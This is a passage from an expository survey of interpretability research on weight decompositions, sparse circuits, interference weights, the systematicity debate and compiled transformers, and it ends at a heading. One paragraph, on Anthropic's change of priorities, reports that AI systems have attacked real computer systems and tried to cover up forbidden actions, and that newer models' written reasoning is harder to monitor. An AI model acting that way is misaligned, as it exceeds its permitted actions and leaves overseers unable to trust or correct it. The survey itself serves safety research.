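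When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final predictions too, the best of these beat the subcomponents, but only under the conditions they were trained in. Transcoders trained with the original model's activations as input raised the loss by as little as 0.18 nats when tested with the same kind of input, but by 2.9 to 3.5 nats when each received a stream that earlier transcoders had altered. The subcomponents were more consistent, raising it by 0.32 to 0.42 nats in every test. Transcoders can apparently learn to correct for the particular errors that arise in training, which the original layers never do. Subcomponents have less room to do this because they are parts of the original matrices.

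The method also shows little of the feature splitting that occurs in larger sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition with between half and four times the original number of subcomponents, and each time 6,500 to 7,000 of them were active at least once per million tokens. The requirement about removal explains why. Suppose a decomposition had ten narrow copies of one subcomponent, each of which gave the right output alone. Any or all of the other nine could be left in place too, so the output could be up to ten times as large as it should be.

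They also looked for direct signs of splitting. Among the features of a small transcoder, 57.0% had more than one close match in a transcoder eight times as large, compared with 2.7% for subcomponents. The low figure for subcomponents is weaker evidence against splitting than it seems, because subcomponents from separate runs often have no close match at all. The steady number of active subcomponents is better evidence.

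Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether the subcomponents have describable meanings by giving a language model several passages on which one subcomponent was important and one passage on which it was not, then asking the model to identify the passage that didn't belong. The subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, but only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

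### Subcomponents in attention layers

The method also works on attention layers, whose computations are often spread over several heads. In these layers each token has a query vector and a key vector. The better a token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more information the layer moves from the earlier token to the later one.

In the model's second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent are important on nearly every token. Together they direct attention to the tokens just before the current one. They do this across several heads at once, so interpreting one head at a time would reveal only part of the mechanism. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply, while removing any other query subcomponent in that layer had very little effect.

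Another query subcomponent reads strongly from most linking verbs, such as "is", "was" and "seems". It usually affects the output when the verb follows "it" or "there", as in "there is", but not when it follows "she" or "they", because only words like "it" and "there" provide a matching key. "Linking verbs" correctly describes what the subcomponent reads from, but phrases like "it is" and "there are" better describe when it affects the output.

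### Closing a bracket

Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model continues "< u , v". It gives the correct next token, ">", a probability of 0.547. They found the two subcomponents that contribute most directly to this prediction, in the MLPs of the third and fourth layers, and removed them.

| Subcomponent removed | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.547 |
| The one in the third layer | 0.243 |
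| The one in the fourth layer | 0.158 |
| Both | 0.046 |

The probability moved mainly to other punctuation, such as ")". The model still seemed to predict a closing symbol, but no longer specifically an angle bracket.

Information about the "<" has to reach the later token through attention. The second layer copies this information forward partly because it always attends to recent tokens. In the third layer, a query specific to closing brackets matches keys that mark opening ones. The information that the second layer copied helps trigger this query. Removing the relevant attention outputs in the second layer reduced the probability of ">" to 0.015. Removing those in the third reduced it to 0.02 and raised the probability of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279, so the third layer helps determine which kind of bracket to close. Removing nearly all of the corresponding outputs in the fourth layer had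 little effect, leaving the probability of ">" at 0.498.

These experiments tie particular pieces of the weights to a particular step, which a description of the activations cannot do. But the full trace contains 158 subcomponents, and it records how strongly one influences another on this prompt but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the trace alone. A thorough search can also find combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents whose removal ruins the output, which matters for whether many such traces could together explain the whole model.

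### Decomposing only chosen inputs

Decomposing every matrix of a large model on all kinds of text would take an enormous amount of computing. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) therefore decompose only what a model uses on chosen inputs.

Running the usual method on those inputs alone can produce the wrong subcomponents. Suppose the only chosen input to the two-by-two matrix is (2, 2). A subcomponent that writes (1, 2) gives the right output whether it reads along (1, 1), (2, 0) or (0, 2), because each gives 4. But on the input (1, −1), they give 0, 2 and −2, so removing the wrong subcomponent would disturb outputs unrelated to the chosen input.

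Vigouroux and Sharkey solve this by training on ordinary text as well. Each matrix has a catch-all component, which is what remains after subtracting the subcomponents. On ordinary text the catch-all stays in place and does most of the computation. On the chosen inputs the method tries to remove it in the most damaging way, so the subcomponents have to produce the output by themselves. The method counts the subcomponents needed on each kind of text, which favours ones that are seldom needed on ordinary text.

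In one experiment, they decomposed the parts of the four-layer model used for CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. They found 1,638 subcomponents, using about 7% of the computing that the full decomposition took. A model made of only these had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS, and 2 or more on every other language they tried. On English text it mostly predicted "the". A divergence of 0.6 is large, so the subcomponents capture the model's knowledge of CSS only roughly. Some were surprisingly specific, including one that was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python.

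In another experiment, Vigouroux and Sharkey used a 12-layer model and two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The decomposition found 248 subcomponents for the two prompts. Removing the ones specific to either prompt erased the model's ability to complete that prompt, with almost no effect on other text. When they repeated the decomposition without ordinary text, removing the resulting subcomponents did widespread damage.

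They then took two pairs of subcomponents, each with one member for "numpy" and one for "pandas", and swapped the directions that the members of each pair write to. The model now completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions for most other tokens hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the directions mean what they appear to mean, because training had only tested the effects of shrinking or removing subcomponents. But the two completions are short, memorised sequences, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect knowledge about the world to be harder to edit. They also warn that if a model has several redundant ways to do something, the decomposition may find only one and leave the others in the catch-all.

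### Tying components to features

Bushnaq and colleagues judge a subcomponent by how it affects the model's final predictions. In a deep model, a change in an early matrix passes through many layers before it reaches those predictions, so its effect is harder to learn from. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) instead trains each component on the output of its own matrix and ties it to a feature of the activations.

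Their method reads the residual stream with an encoder like that of a sparse autoencoder, which finds a few active features for each token. Each feature switches on one component of the matrix. For an input x, the reconstructed output is

g₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + g₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …

where v and u are the directions a component reads from and writes to, and g is 1 if its feature is active and 0 if not. Training reduces two errors at once, one in rebuilding the residual stream from the features and one in rebuilding the matrix's output from the components.

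Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models and had a language model pick the odd one out of five passages. Random guessing would score 0.20. They also tested the earlier method and a transcoder, which they show is a special case of their own approach.

| Model | Components tied to features | Transcoder | Adversarial decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
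| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

The earlier method was no better than guessing on Gemma and barely better on Qwen. Cao and colleagues ran it themselves, on models far larger than the one it was developed on, so better settings might improve its scores. Their own components also allowed more precise changes. In Qwen-3-8B, they removed the components that most affected a chosen feature and measured how far the effect was confined to that feature. By this measure, removing their components did 6.7 times as well as removing random ones, compared with 0.9 times for the earlier method's components.

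GPT-2 small was the only model in which they decomposed every weight matrix, 72 in all. To find connections between components, they calculated the overlap between what one component writes and what another reads, called a virtual weight, and multiplied it by a measure of how strongly the two are active together. In one MLP layer, this linked a component for news organisations such as NBC and Fox to one that is active in news contexts more generally.

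Cao and colleagues also studied how GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Earlier research had identified the attention heads that lead the model to predict "Mary". They found a component for repeated names in one early head and a component for tokens that follow a name in another early head. Both feed a later head that helps the model avoid the repeated name. Removing one query component and one key component from the later head's weights largely suppressed its attention pattern.

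Cao and colleagues also tried requiring that the components sum to the original matrix and that any combination of unneeded components be removable, but they dropped both requirements because the effects were mixed or harmful. Without them, the components reproduce what the matrix does on typical activations but need not sum to the matrix itself. The transcoder also scored slightly higher on Qwen. At this scale, the methods that find the most readable components have so far relied on features of the activations.

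### Training a network to be legible

All these methods try to untangle the weights after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed the training instead, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has so few connections that a person can follow them individually.

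The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still did well when they fixed every activation outside the circuit at its average value. At any given level of performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. When they deleted a circuit and kept the rest of the model, the model did much worse on that circuit's task.

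The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes (neurons or single channels) and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as the key to locate the start of the string, and copies the second neuron's output from there to the end of the string. The sign of the copied number determines which mark the model predicts. People can read this part of a trained network almost as they would read the hand-built unit for "and", because each part has a meaning and each connection has a visible reason.

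Another circuit determines whether the model ends a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far, and a high average indicates that one list is nested inside another. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. As also predicted, it closed a flat list with two brackets after a code comment containing unmatched opening brackets. These correct predictions about new inputs are strong evidence for the interpretation.

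But the tasks are very simple, and the circuits are not always so clean. The main parts of the circuit for strings have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. The six channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without already knowing the task. In more complicated tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things.

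A sparse model is easier to interpret, but it needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a fixed total size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both simplicity and capability, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists this limit and the computing needed for training as obstacles. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

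They suggest using sparse models to explain ordinary ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with maps that translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to predict a single quotation mark after a string that had opened with a double one. A similar change to a channel for lines that end in a colon had a weaker effect.

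Researchers can limit the activations instead of the weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active on any token. A language model given only a neuron's description was right 87% of the time about whether the neuron was active, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss.

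### Whether a single weight has a meaning

If sparse training makes circuits readable, it might also give single weights a meaning of their own. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether it is possible to describe briefly when a weight matters, in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short programs that might pick out such tokens.

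To score a program, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim restored the weight only at the tokens the program selected, and then only at the other tokens. Suppose that removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it at the selected tokens reduces this increase to 0.0002, those tokens account for 80% of the weight's effect. If restoring it at the other tokens reduces the increase to 0.0009, they account for 10%. A program passes if the selected tokens account for at least 75% of the effect and the others for at most 25%. It must also select no more than half of all tokens, because otherwise a program that selected every token would pass. The researchers then repeated the test on ten new samples of text and counted only the weights whose average score was reliably high enough.

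| Model | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues, trained on code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed. One of them mattered around words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted". In the ordinary models almost no weight passed, which supports Bushnaq and colleagues' decision to look for meaning in larger pieces of the matrix. The two story models have the same design, so the difference between them must come mainly from sparsity. Still, in every model at least 85% of the nonzero weights failed. Some of these may have a meaning that a short program can't express, and others have so little effect that the test can't measure it reliably.

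## Whether readings of the parts add up to a reading of the whole

Someone who has correctly described a thousand neurons may still be unable to predict what the network will do with a new sentence. But in the small network that computes "one or the other but not both", anyone who knows that the hidden units mean "or" and "and", and how the output unit combines them, can work out every output without running the network. Such an interpretation is compositional, which means that the meanings of the parts and the way they combine determine the meaning of the whole.

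Philosophers have asked whether a network's activation pattern for a sentence has parts that stand for the words. Researchers who study trained networks ask whether descriptions of neurons, features or weights together explain the whole computation. Both questions depend on whether a part means the same thing wherever it occurs.

### John loves Mary, and Mary loves John

Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity, and in 1988 they argued that networks cannot explain it. In their view, the thought that John loves Mary contains symbols for John, Mary and loving, arranged in a structure. A mind with those symbols and that structure can also form the thought that Mary loves John. The explanation only works if a symbol makes "approximately the same semantic contribution" to each sentence, a requirement that *Behavioural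 vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) quotes from their paper. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed exceptions, such as idioms.

The structure also explains some inferences. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) gives the example of "Ann introduced Bill to Claire", which implies "Someone introduced Bill to Claire". A symbol system derives the second sentence from the first by replacing "Ann" with "someone", and the same step works for any name.

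The definition of a network does not require systematicity. A modeller could include a unit for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John". *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Fodor and his colleague Brian McLaughlin later called the theory "absolutely indifferent" between systematic and unsystematic networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbol system, but argued that the symbols would then explain the systematicity and the network would only be the hardware.

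The definition of a network doesn't guarantee systematicity, but neither does the definition of a symbol system. A grammar in which only "John" may come first would allow "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that such a grammar needs an extra rule, so symbol systems are systematic by default. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argues that compositional representations need not be systematically related at all. If the argument is only about defaults, training matters too, because it can give a network defaults that the definition lacks. Hinton's family-tree network, for example, came to represent people by shared features such as nationality and generation.

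Systematic behaviour would not show that a network has the right parts. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine minds whose language has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, where R is some relation. A list of the four would produce perfect behaviour, but it would not explain why every such mind has all four and no others.

Goodale and Mascarenhas apply this point to a transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained in 2023 on many small artificial languages. In one language, "fep" might name a coloured disc and "blicket" might mean "repeat the disc three times". The model had to work out what "kiki blicket" meant after seeing "blicket" only with other words. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the model struggled with rules slightly outside its training, and was also unsystematic on many problems of the kind it had trained on. But even a perfect score would not show whether the model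 has an internal part that means "blicket".

### Smolensky's tensor products

Smolensky replied with a way to build sentences out of vectors. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same verb, so we can leave it out. Let John be (1, 2) and Mary be (3, −1). Adding them gives (4, 1) for both sentences, so the sum doesn't show who loves whom. Smolensky therefore combines each person's vector with a vector for their role, say (1, 1) for the lover and (1, −1) for the loved one. He combines them by taking their tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other.

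| Pattern | Activations of the four units |
|---|---|
| John as lover | 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| Mary as loved | 3, −3, −1, 1 |
| Sum, "John loves Mary" | 4, −2, 1, 3 |
| Mary as lover | 3, 3, −1, −1 |
| John as loved | 1, −1, 2, −2 |
| Sum, "Mary loves John" | 4, 2, 1, −3 |

To find the lover in "John loves Mary", we multiply each pair of activations by (1, 1), add the products and halve the result. The first pair gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the second gives (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), John's vector. Using (1, −1) instead gives (3, −1), Mary's vector. We recover both vectors exactly because the two role vectors are at right angles.

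Fodor and Pylyshyn also required operations that respond to a representation's structure, as *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) explains. The four units allow such an operation. Reversing the signs of the second and fourth activations turns 4, −2, 1, 3 into 4, 2, 1, −3, which changes "John loves Mary" to "Mary loves John". Weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1 make this swap for any two people, without first extracting either name.

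The method needs many more units for sentences within sentences. To represent "Ann knows that John loves Mary", it has to combine the four activations for "John loves Mary" with a role, which takes eight units, and each further level of nesting doubles the number. But the method shows that a network can represent sentences compositionally while every unit takes part in representing every word.

### Whether the constituents do any work

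Fodor and McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the constituents in Smolensky's vectors cannot cause anything. When "John loves Mary" is written on a page, the word "John" is on the page too and can affect a reader. But when the network represents the sentence, its units have the activations 4, −2, 1 and 3, and the pattern for John as lover, 1, 1, 2, 2, does not occur among them. One could equally write the activations as the sum of 4, 0, 1, 0 and 0, −2, 0, 3, which stand for nobody. Since only the actual activations have effects, Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that the constituents explain nothing about what the network does next.

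They were right that the four numbers alone don't determine how to split them. The same problem arises for weights. The two-by-two weight matrix can be split into rank-one subcomponents or into columns, and only the inputs could show which split is better.

How the network uses the activations can still support one split over another. Suppose Ann's vector is (2, 0). If we subtract the pattern for John as lover and add the one for Ann as lover, the activations become 5, −1, −1, 1. The lover is now Ann, and the loved one is still Mary. If the rest of the network then answers every question about the lover as it would for Ann, and its other answers don't change, the constituent has a causal effect even though no unit holds it separately.

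In one experiment of this kind on a language model, exchanging the "spider" and "ant" directions changed the model's answer about the number of legs. Parts of a vector can therefore affect a model's output, but only if the weights use them. Many such exchanges failed, which suggests that the weights don't always do so.

Fodor and McLaughlin's other complaint, that nothing guarantees systematicity, is harder to answer. Smolensky's network is systematic because he gave every person the same two roles. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, he accepted that making a network systematic takes considerable ingenuity, whereas symbol systems are systematic almost automatically. For a trained network, we have to find out case by case which constituents it has.

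### Large weights that do nothing useful

Even if every feature in a network had a correct label, we would still need to know how the features affect each other. Multiplying out the matrices gives virtual weights, which are the direct effects between parts. These seem to provide what we need, except that when features overlap, the weights between them overlap too.

The directions of the three features A, B and C from the earlier example are 120 degrees apart in two dimensions. If one layer writes these features and the next reads them, the virtual weight from each feature to itself is 1, and the weight to each of the others is −0.5. The six negative weights are interference weights, which are side effects of fitting three features into two dimensions, but someone who read them would think that A is evidence against B. Olah and colleagues trained two small networks on the same task from different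 random starts. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Olah and colleagues suggest that interference weights may be the main obstacle to understanding a model as a whole.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, trained on English text and code. They replaced its neurons with the 4,096 features of a transcoder, which imitates the MLP layer, and calculated every virtual weight between the tokens, positions in the text, features and possible next tokens. In the table, "inputs" means the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions together.

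| Virtual weights | Number (millions) |
|---|---|
| From inputs directly to next tokens | 21.0 |
| From inputs directly to features | 21.0 |
| From features to next tokens | 16.8 |
| From inputs through attention to next tokens | 83.9 |
| From inputs through attention to features | 83.9 |
| Between pairs of inputs, setting where attention goes | 104.9 |
| Total | 331.4 |

With a correction for the transcoder's errors, these 331 million weights reproduce the transformer's outputs exactly. But the model could not have learned each one separately. For example, the 16.8 million direct weights from tokens to next tokens are all computed from only 2.1 million numbers in the original model.

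Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the name of a neurotransmitter. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", although none of the three paths to the output gives "E" its highest score. The direct path scores "Mrs" highest, attention "ely", and the MLP "ATION", which would make the nonexistent word "ACETYLCHOLINATION". The model still predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

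The largest direct weight from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes the prediction, the prediction gets worse. A mislabelled feature can't explain the weight, because "IN" and "utions" are both tokens.

### Effective weights and helpful weights

Turner and colleagues used two measures to find out which weights matter. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, and helpfulness is how much the loss rises on average when they remove the weight. Removing a harmful weight lowers the average loss, so its helpfulness is negative.

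For a weight w from a source token to a possible next token with probability p, the effectiveness is about ½w²p(1 − p), averaged over the text. Suppose a weight of 2 leads to a token with a probability of 0.0001, and a weight of 1 leads to a token with a probability of 0.3. When the source token is present, the formula gives 0.0002 for the larger weight and 0.105 for the smaller one. The smaller weight has about 500 times the effect because it acts on a token that could plausibly come next.

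A single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others. If we remove the weight of 1, the loss rises by 0.79 nats when its token is the correct one and falls by 0.21 nats when it is not. If the token is correct 30% of the time, the weight helps by 0.09 nats on average. Real effects are often much smaller, so Turner and colleagues needed a billion tokens to estimate the helpfulness of a sample of weights.

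Helpful and harmful weights appeared at every size. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text were helpful and easy to understand, since they led to Chinese punctuation and parts of Chinese characters. But the largest weights from a feature for the ends of French and other European words led to Arabic script.

In another case, reading one set of weights at a time led to the wrong conclusion. A feature was strongly active only on line breaks, but its largest positive weights came from positions in the text, as if it measured how far into the text a token was. But position also affects the feature through attention, in almost exactly the opposite way, so the two effects add up to nearly a constant. The feature actually depends on nearby code, such as the word "public", and negative weights keep it from activating on other kinds of blank space.

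Sorting by effectiveness works better than sorting by size. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", and "E" moves to second. In each of the six groups of weights, the most effective helpful weight has at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights are mixed.

When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70% of the weights, the loss rose by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, 17 times as many as the transformer has parameters. Cutting the number of weights to roughly the transformer's parameter count made the predictions much worse.

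A better measure of importance would probably not help much, because about half of the weights that Turner and colleagues sampled lowered the loss on average. The benefit is concentrated in relatively few weights, and they estimate that keeping 2.4% of all the weights would preserve 90% of it. But that is still 8 million weights, and the estimate does not account for the effect of removing many weights together.

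The parts of this model do add up arithmetically, since the virtual weights give the exact output, but the attempt to read each weight as something the model has learned fails. Turner and colleagues think this may be because of the choice of parts. If the model sorts tokens by language or part of speech, for instance, a few weights between those groups might replace millions between single tokens. The transcoder also had some polysemantic features. The model's loss was still falling when training ended, so longer training might have removed some of the harmful weights.

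### Combining explanations of single inputs

One way to avoid interference is to explain a model's behaviour on one input at a time and combine the explanations later. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that perfect explanations of single inputs can still be worthless when combined. Someone could invent a separate piece of the weights for each training input, chosen to give the right output for that input, then add one more piece to make the total equal to the original weights. This decomposition would need only one piece per input and would make no errors on the training data, but it would be a lookup table that could be built without examining the inside of the network.

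The matrix with rows (4, −2) and (1, 3) shows how to detect such a table. It turns (2, 2) into (4, 8) and (3, 1) into (10, 6). A lookup table for these inputs could use one piece with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2) for the first input, and another with rows (3, 1) and (1.8, 0.6) for the second. Each piece alone gives the right output for its own input. But if both pieces are present when the input is (3, 1), the first adds (4, 8), and the output is (14, 14) instead of (10, 6).

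This is why Bushnaq and colleagues require that the unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination, not only all together. Suppose one set of pieces explains how the model closes a bracket and another explains how it chooses a pronoun. If the requirement holds, the two sets together still give the right output in both cases. One could then keep merging explanations until they covered the whole model.

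In practice, the requirement holds only roughly. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the combination of supposedly unneeded subcomponents whose removal would most damage their four-layer language model. The table shows the KL divergence from the original predictions after searches of different lengths.

| Steps in the search | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
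| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave the same probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would have a divergence of at most 10.8, and the last two figures are higher than that. After a long search, the altered model assigns high probability to the wrong tokens.

But these are worst cases, and merging explanations might never produce them. Removing the same subcomponents at random does far less damage. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because a long enough search can exploit tiny amounts of interference from parts that normally do almost nothing. Counting all those parts as needed would make the explanations too long to be useful. They suggest asking which combinations people would actually remove when studying or editing a model, but they don't know how much robustness merging requires.

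### Why an attribution graph is not a computation

Researchers often explain a model's response to a single prompt with an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly each part of the model influenced the others. Olah and colleagues turned to these graphs largely to avoid interference weights. Many virtual weights connect features that are never active together, and these weights don't appear in a graph of a single prompt.

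A graph of influences still doesn't show how the parts combine. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, subtracts 1 and turns negative results into zero. On a prompt where both inputs are 1, its activation is 1, and a small change in either input changes the activation by the same amount. A neuron that did the same sum but kept negative results would have the same graph for this prompt, so nobody could tell from the graph which of the two the model contains. Yet they behave differently when both inputs are 0, where the first gives 0 and the second gives −1.

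The strengths in the graph can also be wrong, because researchers usually estimate them from the effects of very small changes. For example, a sigmoid unit with one input of 1, a weight of 20 and a bias of −10 has a sum of 10 and an activation of almost exactly 1. A small change in the input hardly affects the activation, so the estimated influence is only 0.0009, but removing the input would lower the activation to nearly 0. Bushnaq and colleagues warn of the same error in attention layers.

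To merge graphs into an account of the whole computation, researchers would have to replace each arrow with the function it stands for. Bushnaq and colleagues have begun to study how subcomponents interact inside neurons. Their early results, which they call far from definitive, suggest that the interactions are simpler than they might have been.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much of the work on features and virtual weights, used to aim mainly to understand models completely by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team has turned to work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction.

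Lindsey's reasons include the growing difficulty of monitoring models by reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was representing internally when it acted. These are reasons to want partial answers soon, but they do not show that a complete decomposition is impossible. Still, a team that expected to have one soon would have had less reason to change course.

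Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress on them. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal and suggests that better measures of interpretability could lead to a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. It cites sparse models like those of Gao and colleagues as grounds for this, but acknowledges that randomly chosen neurons in them are much harder to interpret than the neurons in the published circuits.

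### What would settle the dispute

Gao and colleagues put their reading of the small circuit for closing brackets to a demanding test by using it to predict, correctly, that the model would fail on long lists. But success on one task can be misleading. Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori, who found that circuits in sparse models can be small and readable and still misrepresent what the model does.

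To test this on a whole model, researchers could merge the explanations of 10 prompts, then 1,000, then 100,000, checking each time whether the merged parts still gave the right outputs on all the prompts so far. If the outputs stayed accurate and the number of parts levelled off well below the total, the explanations would add up to something simpler than the network. If every new batch of prompts required many new parts, the merged account would look more like Bushnaq and colleagues' lookup table.

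That experiment would test the parts but not people's descriptions of them. Tigges and colleagues simulated single neurons from their descriptions. Simulating every neuron at once would test whether the descriptions are also accurate enough together, since small errors in thousands of neurons could add up to a large one. If the model still predicted new text nearly as well, and the descriptions and connections were short enough for people to use, that would settle the dispute for that model in favour of compositional readings.

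A failure would be less conclusive, because someone could always propose a different way of dividing the network. The best place to look for convincing negative evidence is a model as small as Turner and colleagues' transformer, where researchers can try many divisions and measure the effects of the weights directly. If none of those divisions gave a readable account of a single layer with 2.9 million parameters, there would be little reason to expect one for a model with billions.

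## Whether meanings can be set by hand

Besides merging explanations, people can test whether they understand a network by trying to write one themselves, or to change one and get the effect they intended. Someone who knows why weights of 4 and 4 and a bias of −6 compute "and" can raise the bias to −2 to get "or". In larger networks, people have set every weight from scratch, edited a few weights after training, and changed activations while the network was running. These tasks take different kinds of knowledge, and some can be done without knowing what the network's own numbers mean.

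### Rebuilding a circuit that training had found

The builders of KBANN and of the room network named their units before setting any weights. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) instead starts with weights produced by training. InceptionV1 has a group of neurons that detect curves, each at a different angle. Cammarata and colleagues traced these neurons back through the earlier layers and found that the network detects short edges, then lines, then curves. A curve detector has positive weights from detectors of lines that run along its curve and negative weights from detectors of lines that cut across it. The weights for different angles are roughly rotated copies of each other.

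They then wrote a program that filled in the weights of an empty network according to this description. The hand-written neurons responded to curves at different angles much as the trained ones did. This is good evidence that the description was right, because the program produced working weights from it without using any of the original numbers. But curves are a favourable case, since their geometry fixes most of the weights once the description is right, and nobody has a comparable geometry for something like legal arguments.

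### Compiling a program into weights

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) describes RASP, a programming language in which each operation corresponds to something a transformer layer can do. One operation selects positions in the text, as attention does, another averages the values at those positions, and others work on each position separately, as an MLP layer does. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) then built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

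Take a program that counts how often the letter x occurs. In RASP, it selects the positions that hold an x and asks how many there are. Attention calculates averages and can't count directly, so the compiled network puts a start marker before the text and works out the count from an average. On the text "x a x", it does this as follows:

1. The residual stream has one number for "is the start marker", one for "is x" and one for "is a". Each is 1 or 0.
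2. An attention head has key weights of 100, 100 and 0 for these numbers, so the start marker and both x's get a score of 100 and the a gets 0. Softmax turns the scores into shares of 1/3 for each of the three high-scoring positions and practically nothing for the a.
3. The head copies the number for "is the start marker" with a weight of 1. The average is (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3. For a text with n x's, it is 1/(n + 1).
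4. Neurons in the MLP layer turn this average back into a count. Each has an input weight of −1,000, a steep sigmoid and an output weight of 1, and they differ only in their biases.

| Number of x's | Average | Neuron with bias 750 | Neuron with bias 417 | Neuron with bias 292 | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

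(*Tracr* builds these steps from ReLU neurons, but the principle is the same.) Three neurons can count only to three, and counting each additional x takes another neuron.

We can explain every number. For example, 750 is 1,000 times 0.75, which is halfway between the averages for no x and one x. But someone who found a weight of −1,000 and a bias of 417 in an unfamiliar network would struggle to see that these numbers are used for counting, because they would first have to work out that the input is 1/(n + 1). Lindner and colleagues therefore proposed testing interpretability methods on compiled networks, where anyone can check a reading against the program. Failing this test counts against a method, but a method that passes might still fail on a trained network, where each variable may not have its own number.

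### Adding ten-digit numbers with five parameters

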